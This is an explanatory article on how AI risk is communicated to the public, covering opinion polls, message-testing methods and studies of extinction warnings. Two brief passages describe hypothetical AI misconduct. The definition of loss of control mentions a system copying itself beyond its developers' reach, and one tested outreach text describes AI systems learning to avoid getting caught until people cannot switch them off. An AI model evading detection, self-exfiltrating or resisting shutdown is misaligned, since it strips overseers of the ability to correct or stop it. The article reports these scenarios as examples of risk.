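# Communicating AI risk to non-experts: which messages work, how we know, and the uneasy relation with climate activism

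## How AI risk became a matter for public campaigns

Communicating AI risk means explaining the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to people who do not build or study it. Researchers, charities, journalists and protest groups have all done more of this since 2023. Some mainly want to inform the public, while others want public pressure to make governments slow or restrict the most advanced systems. The AI safety movement consists of the organisations and volunteers who campaign for such limits because of AI's catastrophic risks. Its members disagree over the frame, meaning the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. Some would open a leaflet about AI with jobs, others with children or human extinction.

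### The risks and the audiences

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI's help, as when a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's relative or a terrorist asks a chatbot for advice on a pathogen. Loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, for instance because the system has copied itself to computers its developers cannot reach.

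Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control and misuse could each lead to it, but the terms are not interchangeable. A company could lose control of a system, lose money for a week and then recover, so asking people about loss of control is a poor way to measure how many fear extinction.

Present harms are harms from AI that are already happening or expected soon, such as job loss, bias, harm to children or local pollution from data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. The term refers only to timing, so these harms can be of any size. Job loss, for example, could hurt one trade or disrupt a whole economy.

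Campaigners address three audiences. The general public can vote, complain and boycott products, but most people have little time for AI policy. Politicians and officials are few, but they can write rules, and they pay close attention to what they believe voters care about. Potential activists are the small part of the public who might give up their time to call a legislator's office or protest outside a company's headquarters. A briefing on testing standards that interests a minister's adviser may well bore people at a public meeting.

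### From expert advice to public campaigns

For most of its history, the AI safety movement worked out of public view. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article, describes this "inside game", in which people worried about advanced AI took jobs at the companies building it, advised governments, or lobbied from think tanks. They had some success. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that included transparency requirements, the UK set up an institute that hired researchers from leading companies to evaluate their models, and EU legislators wrote testing and transparency duties into the AI Act of 2024. But President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU has since postponed parts of its law. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, concluded in 2025 that most advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected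 from broader public energy".

Two appeals in 2023 reached people outside that circle, although experts led both. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the letter, the statement made no specific demand, which may help to explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

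How much the public noticed is in dispute. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) regards the one-sentence statement as the most successful effort of its kind at winning attention, but argues that the attention led to little. It reports that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. It attributes the weak response partly to people's reluctance to think about death. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigns to lead with present harms, so they have a stake in this reading. Search volume is also a limited measure, because a minister who had read the statement had no need to look it up. Governments did act in autumn 2023: Biden's order came in October,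 and the UK held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November. The appeals may have influenced officials while largely failing to reach the wider public.

Campaigners aimed more clearly at a mass audience in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers. The book argues that building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development by international agreement. A handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, the UK and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices and told the publication Transformer that a small, brief protest he had attended earlier was no way to put pressure on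 a company. Opponents of regulation were organising too. In August, a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured the industry's agenda.

By 2026 the warnings had spread to cinemas, video channels and city halls. *The AI Doc*, a feature documentary, presented the arguments of both people who feared AI and people who were hopeful about it. Kurzgesagt, a popular channel of animated science videos, and *The Ezra Klein Show*, a podcast, ran alarming episodes. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) recommended both to readers who wanted something to send to their friends. Wiblin writes for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, but this article was for people who would keep their present jobs. Wiblin asked them to speak up at home, post online and visit their representatives. A photograph with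 Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

By October, leaders of frontier AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

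### Concern, salience and mobilisation

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. His answer is an example of concern, meaning how worried people say they are about an issue when asked.

Another driver might have the same worry but choose a candidate based on fuel prices and health insurance, without ever looking up that candidate's views on AI. AI has low salience for her. Salience is how important people find an issue compared with others competing for their attention and vote. She has also never signed a petition about AI, contacted her representative, joined a group or gone to a protest. Getting people to do such things is called mobilisation. A pollster who asked only whether AI worried her would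 count her on the campaigners' side, even though candidates could ignore AI without losing her vote.

Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on earlier research in political science, write that the difference matters for policy because elites and institutions largely determine the outcome when an issue has low salience. In the United States, they write, this favours a well-funded technology lobby. Climate campaigners face the same problem. Deiseroth (2026), who spent years running a progressive polling firm, observes in *I know a misleading climate poll when I see one* that generic climate messages always test well. Most voters express concern about the climate, but the issue is not salient for them, and Deiseroth thinks campaigners mislead themselves when they treat concern as proof of salience.

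### What people say about AI

Unease about AI has grown in the United States. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, TechSpot reported, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%.

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 US adults more specific questions on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI technology in the country was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about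 the government protecting workers.

AP-NORC interviewed only Americans, although Wiblin cites the poll as evidence that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing "dangerously fast". People could also answer "too fast" because they fear for their jobs or because they fear a catastrophe, and they could rate human control as very important while believing that it is perfectly secure.

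Questions that mention a trade-off are more informative. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*. British opinion looks similar. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), which uses an Opinium survey of a representative sample of 2,000 UK adults on 16–29 April 2026, reports that 66% want close regulation of AI companies even if it slows development and innovation. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, thinks the public wants AI done better rather than slower, while Bobby Duffy, who directs its Policy Institute, sees an instinct to move more carefully. The 66% fits Duffy's reading better, because those respondents explicitly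 accepted slower development. Simperl's reading has some support from the 43% who expect to use AI in future, compared with 26% who do not.

Many people who worry about AI job losses do not worry about losing their own jobs. In the same British study, 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but only 38% were worried about AI replacing their own job. In the United States, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

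Concern about loss of control is harder to track. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as holding steady at around 60%. They cite a 2023 survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Seismic's own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. They add that other studies give a mixed picture, and that some polls suggest a decline in concern about AI harms.

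The 60% should count as a trend only if each figure comes from the same question. Two organisations that survey different populations can both get 60% by coincidence, and changing "concerned" to "very concerned" could produce an apparent decline. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results in this field depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing, and they list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among its critical gaps.

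### Where AI ranks, and what people do

AI ranks much lower when pollsters ask what matters to people's votes than when they ask what worries them. AP-NORC asked 1,119 US adults about the most important issues in their vote on 8–12 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Of these, 85% chose the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. EconoTimes reported that 35% chose AI. These shares add up to 337%, so respondents could clearly choose many issues, and the 35% includes people for whom AI was a fourth or fifth consideration.

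Other pollsters found that the same issues ranked highest. In a Pew survey, 84% of registered voters said the economy was "very important" to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The leading issues in Gallup's poll were the economy, health care and the Iran war (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). About eight in ten voters said lowering the cost of living should be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and roughly seven in ten said the same about ending the war (Sanders and Catalini 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

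Data centres, whose harms are present and local, are a partial exception. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans opposed building one locally, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. By October, 30% of voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their choice for Congress, compared with 47% for the Iran war.

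Politicians' advisers had seen little sign of this in the spring. In April 2026 Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, asked senior congressional staffers to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI and data centres (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). The 6% is not comparable with AP-NORC's 35%, because a limit of three excludes everything below the top few issues. It measures what people close to legislators believed about voters, which affects how legislators spend their time.

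Someone who wants to vote based on AI policy may struggle to choose a party. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on the issue, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

Pollsters have paid less attention to what people do about AI than to what they think. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023 and found that the vast majority concerned what people know and believe about AI. They caution that thoughts and feelings do not translate directly into action. The available signs of political action are modest. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, has said its protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

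Almost all British adults have heard of AI and most have used it recently, so ignorance of the technology is not the obstacle there. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 97% were aware of AI and 59% had used a generative system, one that produces text or images, in the previous three months. Some people act on their doubts by using AI less, which they can do alone and immediately but which legislators are unlikely to notice. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, in *AI*, report from a survey of 2,055 UK adults on 12–15 June 2026 that attitudes have become more negative over three years and that people are choosing to limit their own use of AI tools.

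Campaigners therefore face a public that mostly wants stricter rules but rarely acts to get them. Wiblin wants worried people to talk candidly about catastrophe with friends and representatives, and expects future AI incidents to make the issue suddenly more important to voters. Based on their own message test, Trippenbach and colleagues would start with people's existing worries about jobs and children, then build demand for wider rules.

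## How researchers test whether a message works

A message works if people who receive it think or act differently from how they would have without it. Researchers cannot observe the same person both reading and not reading a leaflet, so they need a comparison, such as the person's own earlier answers or the answers of similar people who read something else. Some popular tests of AI messages make no such comparison and only ask people which message they find most compelling.

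### Before-and-after surveys

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put questions and counterarguments to Soares, and the audience joined in. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate, six lowering it and 54 leaving it unchanged.

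The same people answered both times, so the rise cannot be due to a change in who answered. Outside news is also an unlikely cause, since the event lasted only about an hour. But no comparison group spent that hour on another subject, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from other effects of the event. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel pressure to give a higher number. About 180 people attended, so the analysis leaves out half the audience, who may have been less impressed.

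The answer format also affects the results. Attendees chose from seven ranges, so the median jumped from 50% to 70% when the middle respondent moved up by one range. A reader who saw only the medians would think the talk had three times the effect shown by the means.

### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and then compare their answers or actions. With enough people, the groups will be roughly similar in age, politics and earlier worries about AI, so any large difference afterwards probably comes from what they read.

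Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* to test whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes people's views of it. They recruited US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants answered questions about AI, read one of five packets of articles and answered again. Four packets explained either language models or recommendation systems, with or without the human-like wording. The wording made little difference to people's views. The researchers included the fifth packet, "Doomsday", to check that the experiment could detect a change in opinion after one session of reading. It warned of severe dangers from AI and shifted opinions substantially.

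Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Hou and colleagues excluded people who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test, which cut the sample from 900 to 815. The two packets on language models lost 25 and 38 of their 200 readers, while the two on recommendation systems lost nine and ten. If the language-model articles were harder, the readers left in those groups may have been more careful than those left in the others.

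The basic result of a survey experiment is a difference in means, the average outcome among people who saw the message minus the average in a control group that saw nothing or something neutral. For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition, the mean is the share who signed. In an invented example, 28% of the 430 people who read a message sign, compared with 22% of the 430 in the control group. The difference is 6 percentage points, or about 25 signatures.

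Some of those signatures could be luck. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new people. For two shares p₁ and p₀, in groups of n₁ and n₀ people, it is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

With the invented numbers,

SE = √[ (0.28 × 0.72)/430 + (0.22 × 0.78)/430 ] ≈ 0.029

which is 2.9 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 0 to 12 points. The message may have done almost nothing, or it may have raised signing by half. To make the interval half as wide, the researchers would need four times as many people.

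An experiment on AI messages can realistically have about 430 people in each group. In its funding application on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, Social Change Lab proposed an experiment on AI harms with eight conditions. It tested 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If the participants were split evenly among eight conditions, each had about 430 people.

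### Comparing many messages

By the usual standard, a message that does nothing has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result. If a researcher compares eight useless messages with a control group, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The chance is somewhat lower when all eight share one control group, because their errors are then related. It rises if the researcher also compares the messages with one another, since eight messages make 28 pairs.

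A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With eight comparisons, a difference counts only if luck would produce one that large or larger less than about 0.6% of the time. The invented 6-point difference would fail, because luck would produce a gap of at least that size about 4% of the time.

Picking the message that scored best also exaggerates its effect. If all eight messages truly raise signing from 22% to 26%, and each group has 430 people, the top scorer will, by chance, appear to add about 7 points on average instead of 4. A campaign that wants to know how much its best message raises signing should therefore test it again on new people.

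Researchers can also go wrong by choosing which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data. The choice matters in Social Change Lab's work, where environmental harms ranked first for willingness to act, but Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Many researchers now preregister their studies by publishing their main outcomes and planned analysis before collecting data.

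Honest results can still mislead when they are converted to an index from 0 to 100. A common formula sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 100, then places the rest in between in proportion. The example below uses invented results from two experiments, each with three messages.

| Message | Signed in experiment A | Signed in experiment B | Index in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 25% | 45% | 100 |
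| Children | 24% | 35% | 50 |
| Extinction | 23% | 25% | 0 |

In experiment A the messages work almost equally well, and with a few hundred people per group, their ranking could easily be due to chance. In experiment B the choice of message matters a lot. The index doesn't show this difference. The forum post quotes Social Change Lab's scores of 100 for environmental harms and 14 for extinction without the averages behind them, so readers can't tell which experiment the trial resembles.

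### MaxDiff

Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from a small set. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of their 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions, each with four randomly chosen messages. Each person saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so every message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample (1,063 × 60 ÷ 18).

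The simplest score subtracts a message's "worst" picks from its "best" picks and divides by the number of times it appeared. If an invented message about jobs appeared 3,500 times, and people picked it as best 1,400 times and as worst 525 times, it would score

(1,400 − 525) / 3,500 = +0.25

An extinction message with the opposite counts would score −0.25. If everyone chose at random, all the messages would score about zero.

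MaxDiff makes people choose among messages, which helps because people who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. It also needs fewer participants than a survey experiment, which would take 8,170 people to test 18 messages with 430 people per message and another 430 in a control group.

But the scores are relative. Respondents have to pick a worst message in every question, even when all four are good, and the scores always average zero across the whole set. If the jobs message would raise petition signing by 9 points, the extinction message by 4 and the others by something in between, the extinction message might well finish last even though it persuades people. Likewise, one of the eighteen messages would come first even if none of them worked. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that saw no message, so their design doesn't support their conclusion that existential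 risk "is not an effective theme". They found only that people judged it less favourably than the alternatives.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. One message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero.

A more serious problem is that MaxDiff asks people to judge what would persuade them, and they may judge badly. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought messages were and their attitudes, and defended such ratings as a tool for developing campaigns. O'Keefe disagrees in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019), arguing that such a correlation cannot show that the ratings put messages in the right order. Someone who already fears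 AI may rate every warning highly and also report strong views about AI. Enough such people will produce a correlation, even if the lower-rated of two warnings changes more minds.

### Dial tests

In a dial test, members of a small audience listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as their reaction changes. The researchers plot the average rating against the script to find the sentences where it falls. They usually hold a discussion afterwards and ask the group what went wrong in those sentences.

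Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of tests, in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, the claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly because participants who used AI did not think it was making them dumber. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. A survey could have shown that the first claim was weak but might not have shown why.

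Dial tests are poor at measuring effects. Engagious added a real incident to its second script and credits it with a "sizable persuasive effect". But the new script also differed in other ways, including an acknowledgment that the subject sounded like science fiction. No randomly chosen group heard the new script without the incident, so the test can't isolate the incident's effect. In the discussions, one confident speaker can also sway a whole group.

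Engagious also tested an opposing script full of optimism about technology, and participants found much of it hard to believe. Real opponents would presumably revise their script between rounds too. Some researchers combine methods to make up for the small audiences. *UK Compass*, a report on British opinion, used real-time testing of five policy messages, focus groups and a representative survey of 2,774 adults. The survey can show whether a view that sounds powerful in a focus group is common in the country.

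### From paid participants to the public

Some participants guess what answer the researcher wants and give it. A control group only partly solves this, because someone who has just read three warnings about AI can guess the wanted answer more easily than someone who has read about recycling. It helps to ask participants for a real commitment, such as signing an actual petition with their name and email address.

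Stating an intention takes no effort, so it is weak evidence that someone will act. Social Change Lab planned to measure both intentions and signatures, and according to the forum post, over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is a real action, but the total number of signatures doesn't measure the messages' effect. If 22% of people would have signed without reading a message, the messages added only a few percentage points.

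Participants also give messages an unusual amount of attention. Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 to read seven or eight pages, pass a test and answer questions, which took 38 minutes on average. A leaflet may get a few seconds. Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a message's impact depends on how many people see it and how much it persuades each of them. Suppose a campaign sends out 10,000 copies of a message that adds 6 percentage points to signing among those who read it. If 2% read it, the campaign gains 12 signatures. A message half as persuasive would gain 30 if 10% read it.

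The effects of a message also fade. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that questioned people more than once, and found that the effect of a short article or video clip from partisan media could last up to a week. They also calculated that properly testing repeated exposure would require an unrealistic number of respondents. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because campaigns rely heavily on repetition.

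Most of these studies recruit from online panels, whose members take surveys for money. Trippenbach and colleagues drew on five panel providers, set demographic quotas and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. Such adjustments cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. People who do paid tasks online may be more comfortable with technology than other people, which would bias a study of AI. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair within the panel, but the effect could be larger or smaller among people outside it.

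Many of the people who test AI messages have a stake in the result. Soares gave the Harvard talk and co-wrote the paper about it. Social Change Lab told potential funders that it would advise at least two AI advocacy organisations, and its recent donors included the Climate Emergency Fund. These ties do not discredit its trial, but they are relevant because environmental harms came top. A stake can influence which messages researchers write and whether they publish a disappointing result. Preregistration and open data, which Hou and colleagues provide, make such problems easier to spot.

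### Attitudes and actions

Campaigners often test messages on attitudes, because attitudes are easy to measure, and hope that action will follow. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and action in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults. The experiments used chatbots as the persuaders and real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and pig welfare. One petition opposed facial recognition, but none was about catastrophic AI risk.

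Participants first rated their support for a petition and the organisation behind it. They then talked for about seven minutes with an AI model, which either tried to persuade them to sign or discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards they rated both again and could sign the petition. The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign.

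The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made attitudes more favourable on average. But the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

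Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised petition signing the least of the eight approaches, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. It makes sense that planning produced more signatures than facts did, because a plan makes it easier for people to act on a belief they already hold, even though it gives them no new reason to believe in the cause. Consistent with this, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

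The correlations are less decisive than they look. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also won similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. By contrast, O'Keefe's 2021 review, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies and found that their relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

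Both findings can be true if attitudes are a fair guide to action when researchers compare ordinary variations in wording, but a poor one when some messages argue for a cause and others help supporters act. Campaigns on AI risk use both kinds of message, so a campaign that wants signatures should count them, and should look separately at the results for people who already agree with it.

Signing a petition is also one of the easiest political acts. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants raise money for the organisation by clicking a screen up to 100 times. Persuasion added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Joining a group or spending a Saturday at a protest takes far more effort than either task.

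## Messages about extinction and loss of control

Some of the first tests of extinction messages used ordinary journalism. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. The Observatory, a non-profit that wants the public to know about threats to human survival, ran the surveys in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Participants answered questions, read an article or watched a video, and answered again. One video was a CNN report of Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, and one article was Vox's 500-word case that AI threatens humanity.

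Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. They also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction, and on average 40% of them moved AI up their list afterwards or named it for the first time. This share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven new media items on another 350 Americans and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. Concern rose by 0.7 points after a Fox News video and by 1.5 points after items from The Economist and CNN. The estimated chance of extinction rose most, by 11 percentage points, after a Time article in which Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of AI development. It rose by about 4 points after another Time article, by Barten and Yampolskiy. Since both appeared in Time, the difference may come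 from the text, but with 50 readers for each article it could also be chance.

The Observatory had no comparison group and repeated its questions within minutes of the warning, so its figures probably overstate the effect. Its participants were also unusually open to influence, since only about 7% in the first round and 12% in the second listed AI among the three most likely causes of extinction before the warning.

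### Why some people reject the extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Within days, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults whether they agreed. After adjusting the answers to match the national population, it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed.

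Many of those who agreed must have thought extinction unlikely. The median estimate of its chance by 2100 was 15%, the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% put it at zero. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 26%. Answers also depend heavily on the question's format. When Rethink Priorities earlier offered a choice of words instead of asking for a percentage, an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely".

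To find out why people disagreed with the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 more Americans to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one comment could fit several. The most common theme, in 36% of comments, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% versus 28%).

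Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, though some still wanted someone to monitor it. About 22% thought AI was not a threat yet. One could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that humanity was still here 39 years later. Smaller groups said that people would always control AI because they program it (9%), that AI brings benefits (9%) or that it lacks the sentience or sophistication to do harm (5%). Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

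Some of these people may have objected to the wording more than to the warning. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many comments rejected that comparison. A campaigner might therefore lose fewer people by leaving it out, but Rethink Priorities did not test a version without it. People often give reasons they thought of only after making up their minds, so answering an objection might not change anyone's view. The "not yet" objection was based on the AI of 2023 and has probably weakened as systems have become more capable.

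### Newer tests of belief and concern

By March 2026, many people who came to a talk about extinction already knew the arguments. Kestin and Soares matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after the Harvard talk. Of these people, 42 had heard a great deal about existential risk from AI or called themselves experts, and only one had heard nothing. People who knew less accounted for most of the rise in the average estimate.

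| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, estimates did not differ significantly with familiarity, so experts had about as much room to raise theirs as newcomers did. The experts had probably met the arguments before. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were also better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. But only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support any explanation. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments may have led some people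 to rate their earlier knowledge lower.

The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the organisers had advertised mainly to Harvard's arts and sciences faculty and a bookshop's mailing list. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the extinction statement, compared with 70% of US voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the talk, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%. A talk that raises strong agreement by 12 points among curious newcomers might raise it much less among people who would never have chosen to attend.

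A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence that articles about AI can change opinions. In May 2024, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read only a short definition. On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.24. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and lowered trust in science by 0.22, a side effect that campaigners who rely on scientists' warnings may not want.

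That experiment is only indirect evidence about extinction messages, because its article on risks dealt mainly with jobs, health care, public safety and schools. The researchers excluded people in every group who failed an attention check. They also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this test didn't apply to the control group, so the groups may differ slightly in how carefully their members read. An earlier American experiment tested something closer to an extinction message, a single sentence saying that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no message.

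Messages specifically about loss of control have been tested less. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, compared four short texts. One reported experts' fears, and another explained how an AI can do damage by following its instructions literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. The last described a gradual loss of control in which companies train away the misbehaviour they can see, AI systems learn to avoid getting caught, and people eventually depend on them too much to switch them off.

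Wilson recruited 80 people online and 20 among friends and family. Each read one text and said whether it had changed their views. Of the 100 readers, 79 said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81 said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The average reported change in concern, on a scale from −1 to 3, was highest for the story about loss of control (1.88) and lowest for the text on literal goals (1.24). With 25 readers for each text, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

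Wilson's conclusion that public concern is easy to influence doesn't follow from this design. There was no comparison group that answered without reading a text, and participants judged for themselves whether their concern had changed. The answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", which may have suggested the expected reply. The moderate effect size that Wilson reports as proof of the texts' impact measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, so it would be zero if all four had doubled everyone's concern.

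### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics worry that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention away from present harms, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that took this view: "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. A Lords committee added that it could not rule out catastrophe.

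Critics have mostly made the argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
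3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives have long had influence over policy, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down risks. Companies also respond to present harms that threaten their brands. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called the biased output of its image generator unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes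 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

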